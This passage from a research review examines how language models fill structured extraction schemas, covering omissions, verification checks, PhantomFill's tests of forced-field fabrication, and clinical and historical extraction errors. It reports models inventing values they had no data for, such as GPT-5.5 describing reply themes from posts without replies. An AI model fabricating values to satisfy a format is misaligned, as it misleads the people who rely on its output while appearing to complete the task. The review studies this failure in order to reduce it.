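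Parallel Specialists had the same problem in 5 of its 13 empty fields. For one dataset, the specialist for annotator demographics returned nothing, while other specialists wrote "graduate and undergraduate students" under data collection and annotation protocol. Each specialist retries its empty fields, but without access to the others' output. A final step that compares the empty fields with the rest of the output could recover some of these values.

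The Locator-Extractor can fail more simply when its locating step misses a passage, because the extraction call then never receives that passage. On one medical dataset, it left the collection period blank, although the main description gives the period as 2007–2024. It also scored lowest of the four designs.

But dividing the work doesn't explain all the omissions. ReAct has the full paper at every turn and can use anything it has already found to fill any field. With Sonnet 4.6, it stopped after about five turns on average, out of a limit of 20, so it may have finished too soon.

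The answer key may also favour the single pass. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first filled in every field in a single pass, and people then corrected its answers. If they missed a value that the model had also missed, the key lists that field as blank. Arda and colleagues repeated the annotation of ten papers starting from GPT-5.4's answers, and the single pass still scored better, but GPT-5.4 had also produced its answers in a single pass. The ranking of all the systems stayed much the same on the 376 fields where annotators had replaced the model's answer with their own, which is a stronger check. The gap between 2.4% and at least 10.9% is probably real, but somewhat overstated.

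Some evidence also favours narrow calls. *Every Edge Needs a Quote* (2026) describes a pipeline that extracts facts about which healthcare organisations use which software, each with a supporting quote. The model spliced together separate pieces of text in 6% of quotes when it reported one fact per call, and in 15% when it reported four to seven. This suggests that models get less reliable as they have more to report, although pages with more facts may also be harder to quote from, and a spliced quote is not an omission.

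These findings are compatible if the right way to divide the work depends on the output. A model can process a list of 8,624 creditors a few pages at a time because each record is self-contained, except those that cross a page break. But descriptive fields about one dataset draw on the same sentences, so when separate calls extract them, one call returns a fact while another returns null.

### Checks that delete correct answers

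Some omissions happen after the model has found the right answer. Achkar, Gollub and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale, Cross-Disciplinary Corpus of Systematic Reviews*, extracted details such as search terms and eligibility criteria from the full texts of about 72,700 systematic reviews, which are studies that collect and assess the existing research on a question. To keep out fabrications, they built a pipeline that verifies each value and then tries to repair the gaps:

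1. Qwen3-32B returns a value for each field, along with a supporting quote copied from the review.
2. The software searches for the quote in the OCR text and allows for small differences.
3. MiniCheck, a model trained to check facts against a source, judges whether the quote supports the value.
4. If either check fails, the software replaces the value with null.
5. Qwen tries again on the empty fields, and the new answers go through the same two checks.

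The researchers then compared the output for 60 reviews with the original PDFs. They chose 20 records that were mostly filled, 20 partly filled and 20 mostly null. In many of the partly filled records, the model had found the correct information and the checks had deleted it, mainly when the answer was spread over separate passages. For example, a review might state in one paragraph that it includes only adults and two pages later that it excludes studies not in English. No single quote supports both criteria, so a correct summary of them fails the checks.

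The repair step can't recover such a value because the new answer has to pass the same test. A system could instead accept several quotes for one field and check each part of the value against its own quote, though Achkar and colleagues did not test this.

Most of the nearly empty records were correct, because the files were corrections, supplements or registration documents, which don't describe a review's methods. A high share of nulls therefore doesn't prove that a check is too strict. However, only 9,283 reviews in the final corpus, about 13% of those with a full text, have a value for the databases searched. Systematic reviews normally name these databases, so many of the blanks in this field are probably omissions, although it isn't clear whether the model or the checks caused them.

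The 60-review comparison doesn't include a count of deleted values, so it shows how the checks fail but not how often. The researchers deliberately chose precision over completeness. That is reasonable for a corpus that still has 38,292 usable reviews, since another review can replace one with a missing field. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a clinic, because another patient's record can't replace one from which the software deleted an allergy.

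The Triage + Critique design in CroissantMiner has similar safeguards. Its prompt tells the model to fill a field only when the paper discusses it explicitly, and a later step removes longer answers whose supporting quote the software can't find in the paper. This design left more documented fields empty than any other. It once returned nothing for the annotation platform, although the paper names both Upwork, where the authors hired contractors, and a custom platform they built.

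### The trade between omission and fabrication

Most safeguards against fabrication make a system answer less often. Suppose that a system gives its best candidate for each field a confidence score $s$ and returns null whenever $s$ is below a cutoff $\tau$. Then

$$\text{omission rate}=P(s<\tau\mid\text{answered}),\qquad \text{fabrication rate}=P(s\ge\tau\mid\text{blank})$$

where "answered" and "blank" describe the field in the document. Raising $\tau$ can never lower the omission rate and can never raise the fabrication rate, so a change of cutoff alone cannot reduce both. For that, the system has to get better at separating the fields that have an answer from those that don't.

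In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) measured this kind of trade-off in lists. They asked eight open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to list items such as the requests in an email or the medications in a case report. In some versions, the schema set a minimum of three or five items when the document had fewer. The table shows how often the models returned more entries than there were true items, and what share of the true items they left out.

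| Request | Lists with surplus records | True items left out |
|---|---|---|
| No number given | 34.5% | 17.0% |
| Minimum in the schema | 55.4% | 18.2% |
| Minimum, plus a line allowing fewer | about 31% | 24.3% |
| Maximum in the schema | 35.7% | 20.9% |

The added line was an instruction to list whatever was available if the document had fewer items than the minimum. It cut the share of lists with surplus records by about 24 points and raised the share of missing items by 6 points. Enforcing the minimum in the decoder instead reduced missing items and increased surplus records. Across all the documents, including those with enough items, the models found 91% of the true items, compared with 83% when the request included no number. But where the document had too few items, 90.1% of the lists contained surplus records.

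The other rows show that a change can also make one error worse without reducing the other. Stating a minimum in the schema without enforcing it produced many more surplus records, and the models still missed about as many true items. A maximum caused more omissions and barely changed the surplus. So a developer can't assume that a longer output has fewer omissions or that a shorter one has fewer surplus records.

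A system can return far more of a document without becoming less accurate. On documents of more than 50 pages, Claude Code had higher precision than Gemini 3.5 Flash (89.4% against 83.7%) and more than three times its recall. LlamaIndex's most expensive tier also did better than its cheapest on both measures, with precision of 94.3% against 80.7% and recall of 94.5% against 63.4%, though it cost 7.5 cents a page instead of 1. Misread values and surplus records also lower precision, so these figures don't measure fabrication alone.

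*Two Causes, Not One* (2025) offers a more direct comparison. It tested models on whether an object appears in a photograph, and found that methods that reduce omissions often greatly increase fabrications. Its own method, which adjusts how the model weighs visual evidence for and against an object, reduced omissions without adding fabrications. Whether this would work on blank form fields is unknown.

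When a model checks finished outputs, the form of the question seems to matter a great deal. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tried five kinds of remedy for a checker that overlooks omissions. All of them changed how readily the checker reported a problem, but none made it reliable on a single note. The checker improved when it received a list of concrete facts and had to give a separate verdict on each one. The list alone accounted for about a third of the improvement, and the separate verdicts for the rest. A schema already provides such a list, so a developer could ask whether the document contains a value for each null field, instead of asking whether anything is missing.

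## Inventing values for fields that should be blank

A model fabricated a value when it returned "None known" for the empty allergies box on the clinic's referral form. The empty box has no original value to recover, unlike the smudged phone number. A model may fill it because it doesn't recognise that the answer is missing, because training rewarded answers over blanks, or because the schema doesn't allow a blank.

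A developer can change a schema in minutes, so it matters how much of the problem comes from the schema. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested this by asking thirteen models questions that the input could not answer and varying the answer format.

### One question in three formats

The main inputs are 40 invented social media posts on subjects such as health claims, city policy and finance. Each post comes with its engagement counts, for example 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. The question is how people are reacting, and the model has to answer in one of three formats:

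- Prose. The model writes two to four sentences and is free to point out that it has no replies to judge from.
- A schema with an escape value. Category fields allow "insufficient_evidence", and text fields and lists allow null.
- A schema with required fields. The model must choose a sentiment from a closed list, give a minimum number of themes and supply a representative quote.

PhantomFill's required fields allow no blank of any kind, not even null.

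Usman defines two measures. The Coerced Fabrication Rate (CFR) is the share of outputs with invented values when the fields are required. The Escape Utilization Rate (EUR) is the share without invented values when the schema offers an escape. If $F$ is the number of outputs with at least one invented value and $N$ the number of trials, then

$$\text{CFR}=\frac{F_{\text{required}}}{N_{\text{required}}},\qquad \text{EUR}=1-\frac{F_{\text{escape}}}{N_{\text{escape}}}$$

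A short program can score the JSON outputs because none of the inputs has an answer, so any concrete value counts as invented. Usman used a language model to judge the prose answers. A second judge from a different model family agreed with the first 93% of the time.

The table shows the share of trials in which each model invented a reaction, with models ordered by their rate in prose. Each figure comes from 40 trials, except the two schema figures for Claude Opus 4.8, which come from 53.

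| Model | Prose | Schema with escape value | Schema with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98% | 100% | 100% |
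| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5's results varied the most between answer formats. It invented a reaction in one of its 40 prose answers, in none of its answers with the escape value, and in every answer with required fields. In one case it reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had never received.

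All nine open models also invented a reaction in 100% of trials with required fields, but eight had little room to get worse because they had already invented one in at least 82% of their prose answers. The escape value clearly helped only the larger Gemma model, which still invented a reaction in 60% of trials.

Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0% with required fields because in all 40 trials it broke the format and explained why it could not fill in the fields honestly. Opus did the same in 39 of 53 trials. Sonnet, the mid-sized model, mostly filled in the fields. Usman concludes that resistance to fabrication depends on a model's training, not its size. That is plausible, but three models from one company are weak evidence.

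Haiku's results also count against the obvious remedy of adding an escape value, which raised its fabrication rate from 0% to 58%, presumably because the schema now looked like one it could fill in. If $k$ is the harm from a broken output and $w$ the harm from an invented value, Haiku does better without the escape value on inputs like these whenever $0.58w>k$, that is, when an invented value is more than about 1.7 times as harmful as a broken output.

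Usman repeated the test with the four commercial models on 20 support tickets. Each ticket had details such as its priority and the number of earlier contacts, along with a note that nobody had transcribed the customer's call. GPT-5.5 invented values in 0%, 0% and 100% of trials, almost the same as before. The three Claude models invented nothing in any format, even though Sonnet had invented reactions to the posts at least 90% of the time in the earlier test. When the ticket included the transcript, all four models filled in every required field correctly, so the Claude models were not simply rejecting the schema.

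### Closed lists and free text

On the tickets, how often GPT-5.5 invented a value depended on the field. It had to choose the customer's sentiment from a closed list, give a minimum number of complaints, and provide a representative quote as free text. It invented the sentiment in all 20 trials, the complaints in 3, and the quote in none, writing "no quote available" instead.

A model can write a disclaimer like that in a free-text field, but not in a field that accepts only a fixed list of values. If the clinic's schema had an urgency field that allowed only "routine" and "urgent", a model that follows the schema would have to pick one even if the doctor had left it blank. The same is true of a true-or-false field. Date and number fields have no room for a disclaimer either, although PhantomFill doesn't include them.

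Usman groups lists with a minimum length with closed lists, as fields where a disclaimer doesn't fit. However, each entry in a minimum-length list is ordinary text, so a model can write a disclaimer there. The results suggest that GPT-5.5 can do this, since it invented values in only 3 of 20 trials. The paper's abstract also says that GPT-5.5 invents customer quotes, but the counts for the quote field contradict this.

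An output counts as a fabrication if the model invents a value for even one field. GPT-5.5's 100% fabrication rate on the tickets therefore reflects its answers in the sentiment field. Across all three fields, it invented 23 of 60 values (38%).

PhantomFill rightly counts a disclaimer such as "no quote available" as an honest answer, but a database will store it in the text field as a quote. Like a copied "N/A", it will be included in any count of customers who said something. A null would be just as honest and easier to use.

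### Testing the causal argument

Usman's argument that the format causes fabrication has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The input contains no answer, so any concrete answer is invented.
2. The model can recognise this, because it points it out in prose.
3. The input and the question stay the same while the format changes.
4. Inventions become far more common when the format has no place for a blank.
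5. Therefore the format causes them.

Whether a concrete answer is an invention depends on the field. No one could derive a quote or a list of themes from a count of likes, but likes usually mean approval, so "positive" is a reasonable reading of 12,400 of them. Similarly, GPT-5.5 labelled one customer "frustrated" based on a high-priority ticket and three earlier contacts, and a supervisor skimming the ticket might well have done the same. This is closer to overreach than to fabrication because it starts from something in the document. It is an error if the field asks for the customer's stated mood, but not if it asks for a likely one. GPT-5.5 always filled the sentiment field on the tickets, so accepting a likely mood there would remove most of the evidence of invention from that half of the test.

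There is good evidence that GPT-5.5 and Opus recognise when data is missing, but none for most of the other models. Nine of the thirteen models invented a reaction in more than 80% of their prose answers, where they were free to say they had no data, so the schema can't be the main reason these models invent values.

The formats also differ in ways other than how easily they allow a blank. The schemas have fields for a sentiment, themes and a quote, which imply that replies exist. Comparing only the two schemas mostly avoids this problem, because both ask for the same fields in JSON. GPT-5.5 invented content 0% of the time with the escape value (95% confidence interval 0–9%) and 100% of the time without it (91–100%), so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

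The missing escape value is almost certainly why GPT-5.5 invented values. If a schema doesn't allow blanks, any output that fits it must contain an invented value or a disclaimer, and a closed list rules out the disclaimer. The CFR therefore mostly measures how often a model follows a schema that it can't fill in honestly. GPT-5.5 always did and Haiku never did. That is a real difference between the models, but the schema is at least as much to blame as the model for a CFR of 100%.

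The test setup limits how far the results apply to working systems. Usman ran the commercial models through the coding tools Codex and Claude Code, which may add their own instructions, and argues that these would make the effect look smaller. They could also make it look larger, since a coding agent's instructions may stress completing the task in the requested format. The tools also let the models write prose. Constrained decoding would have blocked Haiku's explanations, so a developer can't infer from Haiku's 0% what it would return in a pipeline that enforces the schema.

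The inputs are synthetic because scoring fabrication by program requires knowing that the answer is absent. The posts are rather artificial, since few companies would ask for the mood of replies they hadn't loaded, but a failed transcription is an ordinary fault. The test also covers only two kinds of input. When fields were required, Sonnet's fabrication rate was 90% on one and 0% on the other, so neither figure would predict its behaviour on invoices.

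### Escape values that go unused

Usman also tested five open models with constrained decoding. When the closed lists had no escape value, the models invented a reaction in 98 to 100% of trials, which this kind of decoding nearly guarantees. A more informative test allowed "insufficient_evidence" for the sentiment and controversy level, and null for the themes and quote. All five models still invented a reaction every time. In 200 trials (the paper's text gives 203), they never used an escape value for the sentiment, themes or quote, though two models used one a total of 12 times for the controversy level.

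The experiment doesn't establish Usman's interpretation of this pattern, which is that the models can produce the escape value but are unwilling to use it when that means not giving an answer. A decoder chooses among the allowed values by their probability. Suppose that a model, if unconstrained, would begin a prose refusal with probability 0.9, "mixed" with probability 0.06 and "insufficient_evidence" with probability 0.02. A decoder that blocks the refusal and always takes the most probable allowed value would return "mixed" in every trial, even though the unconstrained model would usually have declined to answer. The paper reports the models' outputs but not the probabilities, which would show whether the escape value was almost as probable as the value returned or much less probable.

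A simpler possible explanation is that these five models did not detect that anything was missing, since each invented a reaction in 82 to 100% of its prose answers. The 12 escapes in the controversy field are compatible with this, because likes are some evidence of approval but little evidence of how much controversy there was. A model could therefore treat the sentiment as answerable and the controversy level as not. Changing the order of the fields or the wording of the escape value would help separate these explanations.

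For a developer the practical result is the same in each case: these models need more than an escape value.

### Blank fields in real documents

Few benchmarks of real documents report invented values separately from other errors. In LlamaIndex's ExtractBench, Zhang and colleagues name fabrication as the characteristic failure on dense forms, which pack labels, checkboxes and blanks closely together. However, their scores combine it with omissions and misread values. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 95.1% on dense forms and Qwen3.6 35B scored 93.2%. Scores this high can still include many invented values. On the scanned forms, people could mark a value on the page for about 84% of the fields they verified, and most of the others were blank. If 16% of a form's fields are blank, a system could invent values for nearly a third of them and still score 95%.

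Low scores are also hard to interpret. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 78.8% on dense forms, probably in part because it returned nothing for documents with very large schemas.

An invented value can come from elsewhere on the page, as one of their examples shows. On a payment statement from California's public health insurance programme, the status field for individual services is blank. Datalab's extraction service filled it with the status of the whole claim, "APPROVES" in one case and "DENIES" in another. GPT-5.4 Nano filled it with a section heading, although its prompt included two instructions to use null for fields that the document doesn't contain. Claude Code and LlamaIndex's own product left the field blank. A reviewer who searched the page for the invented values would find them all.

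*Scaling Open-Weight Large Language Models for Hydropower Regulatory Information Extraction* (Yoon, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) reports precision and recall separately. The researchers, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, split eight hydropower licences into 209 passages of about 1,000 words and asked seven open models for the same 17 fields from each passage, including the county, the minimum flow and the stream temperature. A single passage is unlikely to cover all 17 fields, so many of the correct answers are null, which the prompt allowed. The last column of the table shows F1 when the model first had to say whether each field was present, answering "yes", "no" or "maybe".

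| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with presence check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.6B | 0.211 | 0.975 | 0.348 | 0.262 |
| Llama 1B | 0.189 | 0.987 | 0.318 | 0.277 |
| Llama 3B | 0.210 | 0.950 | 0.344 | 0.000 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.629 | 0.490 | 0.551 | 0.235 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.697 | 0.575 | 0.630 | 0.041 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.691 | 0.862 | 0.767 | 0.048 |
| Llama 70B | 0.586 | 0.875 | 0.702 | 0.051 |

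The three smallest models found nearly everything in the answer key, but about four in five of the values they returned were wrong. Some of these errors were presumably misreadings rather than inventions. Invention is clearer for stream temperature, where Llama 3B's precision was 0.005. With only 209 passages, that means it returned a temperature for at least 180 of them and got one right.

Yoon and colleagues suggest that models are better at noticing an answer than at noticing that one is missing, because missing text has no features to recognise. This makes sense for running prose, but blanks may be easier to detect on a printed form, where an empty box next to its label shows that nobody answered.

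Their other evidence for fabrication is weaker. They point to two fields, mean and peak annual flow, that are consistently absent from the licences and on which every model scored zero on F1. But when the answer key has no values for a field, F1 cannot rise above zero, whether a model returns 209 nulls or invents 209 values. Some of the recall figures also can't be right. Qwen 14B's recall rose from 0.490 to 1.000 after a filter that could only delete values, which is impossible with a fixed answer key. The answer key also came from GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, not from people. The difference in precision between the small and large models is probably too big for these faults to explain, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

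### Questions about facts that are absent

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, measured fabrication directly and on a much larger scale, although the models answered questions rather than filling in a schema. Roig, of Kamiwaza AI, generated the documents from a database, so the correct answers were known. Some questions were about entities that no document mentions, and others were about optional fields missing from a particular document. The second kind is closer to a blank on a form, but the published fabrication rate combines the two.

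All 35 models are open and were available at the end of 2025. Each received 32,000 tokens of documents, and some also received 128,000 or 200,000. The table shows seven of the models. "Facts found" is the share of questions about a single document that the model answered correctly at 32,000 tokens. The other columns show fabrication rates.

| Model | Facts found | Fabrication, 32,000 tokens | 128,000 | 200,000 |
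|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97.7% | 1.2% | 3.2% | not tested |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 91.5% | 3.4% | 12.4% | not tested |
| GLM 4.6 | 94.8% | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 94.6% | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 95.1% | 26.5% | 30.6% | not tested |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96.7% | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.2% | 49.5% | 56.7% | not tested |

The median model invented answers to 26% of the unanswerable questions, even at the shortest length. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B were about equally good at finding facts, so a benchmark without unanswerable questions would have given them similar scores, but Llama invented answers almost 15 times as often.

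Model size was a poor predictor of fabrication here as well. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 fabricated 40.0% of answers, the 70-billion version 49.5% and the 405-billion version 26.5%. The top results all came from other model families. These findings, which cover far more models than Usman's, support Usman's view that training matters more than size.

Fabrication usually increased with the amount of text. It rose between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens in 19 of the 26 models that Roig tested at both lengths, and all 11 models tested at 200,000 tokens fabricated more than they did at 32,000. This is possibly because more documents contain more values of the right kind that a model could wrongly put in a blank field. Sending the model only the relevant pages should therefore reduce fabrication, but if the selection step misses a relevant page, the output will omit that page's values.

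These are also best-case figures, because Roig chose the temperature that gave each model its lowest fabrication rate. Temperature controls how random the output is, and developers often set it to zero for extraction. This does not protect against fabrication, since a higher temperature gave a lower rate in 48 of 90 comparisons, though usually not by much.

Llama 3.1 8B invented a reaction in 95% of its prose answers on PhantomFill, but fabricated only 40% of the time on Roig's questions at the shortest length. PhantomFill's posts probably prompt more inventions than most documents do, because their engagement counts hint at an answer.

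### Missing images

A model can also invent answers when the image it is asked about is missing. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes a test that removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. OpenAI's earlier model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a likely reason for the improvement. During training, OpenAI removed important content from users' requests and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not do the task. The test with missing images closely resembles this training. The gain was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a broader collection of questions that a model should decline to answer, where GPT-5 declined 53% and o3 declined 44%. So training can nearly eliminate one kind of fabrication without making the model reliable on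 others. GPT-5.5, a later model, still invented a value in every PhantomFill trial with required fields.

A newer study, reported by The Decoder, gave GPT-5.1 questions about images without the images or any sign that they were missing. Models in the study scored higher when they answered as if they could see an image than when the researchers told them to guess. A good benchmark score therefore doesn't prove that a model used the image. In an extraction pipeline, ordinary software can check that every page is attached before the model runs, which is far more dependable than relying on the model to notice a missing page.

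### Changing the schema and the prompt

The easiest remedy, and the one to try first, is to allow null in every field that a document might leave blank and to add an escape value to every closed list. This cut GPT-5.5's rate of invented values from 100% to 0%, and GPT-5.5 with this change was the only combination in PhantomFill that produced neither invented values nor broken outputs.

Usman suggests an automatic check that flags every required closed list without an escape value. This is a sensible precaution, but Usman is wrong that it would have caught every 100% result in the paper, because six open models reached 100% even with the escape value. The small models in the hydropower study also filled in fields that they could have left null. A developer whose model does this probably needs a different model, or checks that reject unsupported values after extraction.

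It is less clear how many omissions an escape value causes. PhantomFill includes control posts with real replies, but the paper doesn't report how often models choose "insufficient_evidence" for these posts, where there is an answer. Barali and Paudel found that a line allowing shorter lists reduced surplus records but increased omissions, so an escape value seems likely to cause some omissions too.

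Telling models not to guess has had mixed results. In an earlier version of the PhantomFill task, telling models not to infer sentiment cut fabrication in prose from 39% to 4%. With required fields, the same instruction made no difference to four of six models. Phi-4's fabrication rate fell from 100% to 0% because it returned null in every field, and Opus rarely invented anything with or without the instruction. Each model had only ten trials, and inventing a value in all ten is compatible with a true rate as low as 72%, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

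A bigger problem is that the instruction and the schema contradicted each other, so no output could satisfy both. Usman doesn't report whether an instruction helps when the schema also allows a blank, which is what a developer needs to know. The instruction is still worth including because it takes almost no effort to add.

Asking whether a field is present before asking for its value failed badly in the hydropower study. Qwen 32B's F1 fell from 0.767 to 0.048, and about 39 in 40 of its values were wrong. Such a large drop, in models that had otherwise done best, looks more like a fault in how the software joined the two steps than proof that the question is harmful. The method still seems promising enough to deserve a better test.

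The last option is a refusal that software can read. On the support tickets with required fields, Opus did not follow the schema and instead returned valid JSON with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. A parser written for the original fields will still reject this, but a program can detect the status and send the ticket to a person, which is harder with a refusal in prose. Usman proposes that companies train models to respond this way. A developer could also let the schema accept either a full record or a refusal with a reason, so that constrained decoding would permit both.

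A refusal of this kind discards the whole record. That is appropriate when a transcript is missing or a file is unreadable, but on the clinic's form it would discard six good values because four boxes are blank. For individual blank fields, the model needs to return null or an escape value instead.

Fabrication rates vary so much between models and document types that published figures can't replace a test on the documents in question. Usman recommends measuring a model's EUR before relying on an escape value. The clinic could start by running its pipeline on blank copies of the referral form, where any patient detail in the output is invented. It could then erase single answers from completed forms, which is probably a harder test because the model may infer the missing answer from the others.

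## Taking too much, or putting it in the wrong field

A wrong value can come straight from the document. On the clinic's referral form, the model misplaced the practice's phone number and overreached by entering "suspected bronchitis", and neither value was what the fields required.

A model that overreaches can also add outside knowledge or include surrounding words, and it can put a value under the wrong record as well as in the wrong field. The table gives invented examples of these errors and of an extra record, with a fabrication for comparison.

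| In the document | Field | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Metformin 500 mg twice daily", no diagnosis | diagnosis | type 2 diabetes | overreach |
| A letter signed by Angela Merkel, no nationality | nationality | German | overreach |
| "Ask for Tom Ellery at the gate" | contact_name | Ask for Tom Ellery at the gate | overreach |
| "Mother had breast cancer at 52" | patient_diagnoses | breast cancer | misplacement |
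| Three invoice lines and a subtotal | line_items | four items | surplus record |
| An empty diagnosis box, nothing about illness | diagnosis | hypertension | fabrication |

Diabetes is a reasonable guess from the metformin, but doctors also prescribe metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome. The nationality is true, though nobody could confirm it from the letter. The contact name contains the right answer, so it is the easiest of these errors to notice and repair. The mother's breast cancer is probably the most dangerous error, because anyone who checks it by searching the letter for "breast cancer" will find the phrase.

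An evaluator whose answer key has null for the diagnosis will count both "type 2 diabetes" and "hypertension" as fabrications. The two errors need different fixes, and a developer can tell them apart by editing the document. If replacing "metformin" with "aspirin" removes "type 2 diabetes" from the output, the model was inferring it from the drug. If "hypertension" still appears whatever the rest of the page says, the model made it up.

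### Conclusions that the record doesn't state

Medical records contain many clues that suggest a conclusion without stating it. In *Automated risk scoring for venous thromboembolism using large language models*, a model assessed patients' risk of blood clots from their hospital records. One item was whether the patient had been confined to bed for more than 72 hours. Where the records didn't mention activity, the model inferred bed rest from notes about a raised limb and a dressing. It also marked a patient as having cancer because of tumour-related orders, although the prompt required explicit evidence for that item.

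*Utilizing large language models for detecting hospital-acquired conditions* describes similar errors in a search for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung. Almost all were false positives. Models took treatment with blood thinners as a sign of an embolism, counted suspected cases as confirmed, and took an earlier clot in a leg vein as evidence of a current one in the lung.

A doctor might draw some of the same conclusions, but the database has only one column for the diagnosis, so an inferred embolism looks the same there as one that a radiologist confirmed.

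A system may also attribute a plainly stated condition to the wrong person. *ClinicalBench* (2026) tested a system that answers questions from hospital records using a graph of extracted facts. Labeling each fact with the person it describes raised accuracy on family-history questions from 63.3% to 73.3%, but didn't change accuracy on questions about negation and duration. So a good part of the confusion arose because the graph didn't record whose condition it was, although more than a quarter of the family-history answers were still wrong with the labels.

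Grammar can cause the same error. *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* covers rewriting rather than extraction, but it includes a terse note about a patient who finds it hard to set boundaries with her mother. The rewritten version attributes this difficulty to the patient's father.

### How a value loses its heading

The meaning of a line often depends on the heading above it. "Diabetes, hypertension" describes the patient under "Past medical history" and a relative under "Family history". Size, bold type and indentation show which lines belong to which heading, but this formatting is lost when software converts the page to plain text. *PrivSTRUCT* (2026), a study of privacy policies, notes that standard web-page parsers also remove this formatting, and it uses a language model to rebuild the headings from the plain text.

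Headings can also be nested. *Heading Hierarchy Reconstruction for Complex and Long Documents with Level-Wise Multimodal Memory* (2026) gives each heading a level, with 1 at the top, and then applies a fixed rule. If heading $i$ has level $l_i>1$, its parent is the most recent earlier heading one level up:

$$\text{parent}(i)=\max\{\,j<i : l_j=l_i-1\,\}$$

Suppose a city directory lists residents under house numbers, and house numbers under street names. If a model mistakes the next street name for a resident, it assigns everyone listed under that street to the previous one, even if it reads their names correctly. If a value depends on its own entry and on $d$ headings, and the model gets each of these right with an independent probability $a$, the value is right with probability $a^{d+1}$. At 97% each, an address that depends on two headings is right only 91% of the time.

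Missing labels have a similar effect within a line. In *Extracting Multifaceted Characteristics of Patients With Chronic Disease Comorbidity*, a model misclassified patients' drinking habits when the record gave the answer without the prefix "drinking status:". In tables, column headings serve as the labels. Zhang and colleagues point out that a header cell spanning several columns can lead to values being assigned to the wrong column.

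Similar values make these problems worse because more than one could fill the same field. A referral may contain a date of birth, a referral date, a date stamp from the post room and an appointment date. All four fit a date field, so constrained decoding can't stop the model from choosing the wrong one. Net, tax and gross amounts on an invoice cause the same problem. In the earlier example of receipt prices that shift by one line, the values are already paired wrongly in the text the model reads.

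### Ten German city directories

*Multimodal LLMs for OCR, OCR Post-Correction, and Named Entity Recognition* (Greif, Griesshaber and Greif, 2025) provides a useful test of headings because its documents contain much the same information in different layouts. The study used three pages from each of ten city directories, printed in German between 1754 and 1870. Most entries list a resident's name, occupation and address. Two models from 2024 and early 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, had to return four fields for each entry: first names, surname, occupation and address.

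Each model worked from a correct transcription, from OCR text and from the page images. The correct transcription matters most here because any error on it comes from interpreting the text, not from misreading characters. For seven of the directories, the table shows the share of fields that matched the answer key, allowing for small spelling differences.

| Directory | Gemini, correct text | Gemini, OCR text | Gemini, images | GPT-4o, correct text | GPT-4o, OCR text |
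|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aachen 1838 | 99.5% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 99.2% | 98.7% |
| Riga 1810 | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.1% | 99.6% | 97.1% |
| Trier 1853 | 96.4% | 95.3% | 96.7% | 96.4% | 96.2% |
| Frankfurt 1778 | 91.9% | 74.3% | 47.8% | 86.8% | 67.7% |
| Lübeck 1870 | 91.4% | 90.8% | 54.2% | 85.8% | 76.1% |
| Dresden 1819 (sub-headings) | 78.7% | 75.6% | 65.9% | 83.5% | 84.9% |
| Leipzig 1753 (sub-headings) | 73.8% | 75.0% | 68.1% | 77.5% | 76.9% |

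On correct text, Gemini got more than 90% of the fields right except in the three directories that group entries under sub-headings. In the third, Dresden 1797, it scored 67.5% from the images. In these directories, a short line such as "nr 4" gives the house number for every entry below it, and Greif and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognise these lines as headings. Riga 1810 is older than Dresden 1819 but had far higher scores, so the age of the print doesn't explain the low ones.

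OCR errors made little difference in the sub-heading directories, which fits this explanation. Those directories are hard to interpret even when every character is right. Frankfurt 1778, by contrast, is hard to read. Gemini did well on it from correct text but lost 44 points when it worked from the images.

On correct text, Gemini matched 97.7% of surnames and 96.6% of first names. It did worse on the two fields that a sub-heading can supply, matching 93.3% of addresses and 81.6% of occupations.

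Part of the problem may be the prompt, which required the models to return null for a missing field, without inferring or reconstructing anything, and to keep each entry intact "as seen in the text". A model that followed this literally would leave the house number blank for a resident whose entry doesn't repeat it. None of the four sample outputs in the prompt shows how to carry a heading down to the entries below it. The low scores probably combine misplacements with omissions that the instructions encouraged, and the published figures don't separate the two.

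The scoring also leaves out errors in the number of records. Greif and colleagues dropped a directory from a test if the output had the wrong number of rows, so extra or missing entries didn't lower the average. GPT-4o, working from the images, returned the right number of rows for only three of the ten directories, and it scored 58.4% on those.

### Newer models on similar layouts

Greif and colleagues also tried an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in a chat window. It matched 85.9% of the fields and 83.6% of the addresses from the images, compared with 80.9% and 70.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They report that it no longer seemed to struggle with sub-headings, but they don't give its scores for each directory.

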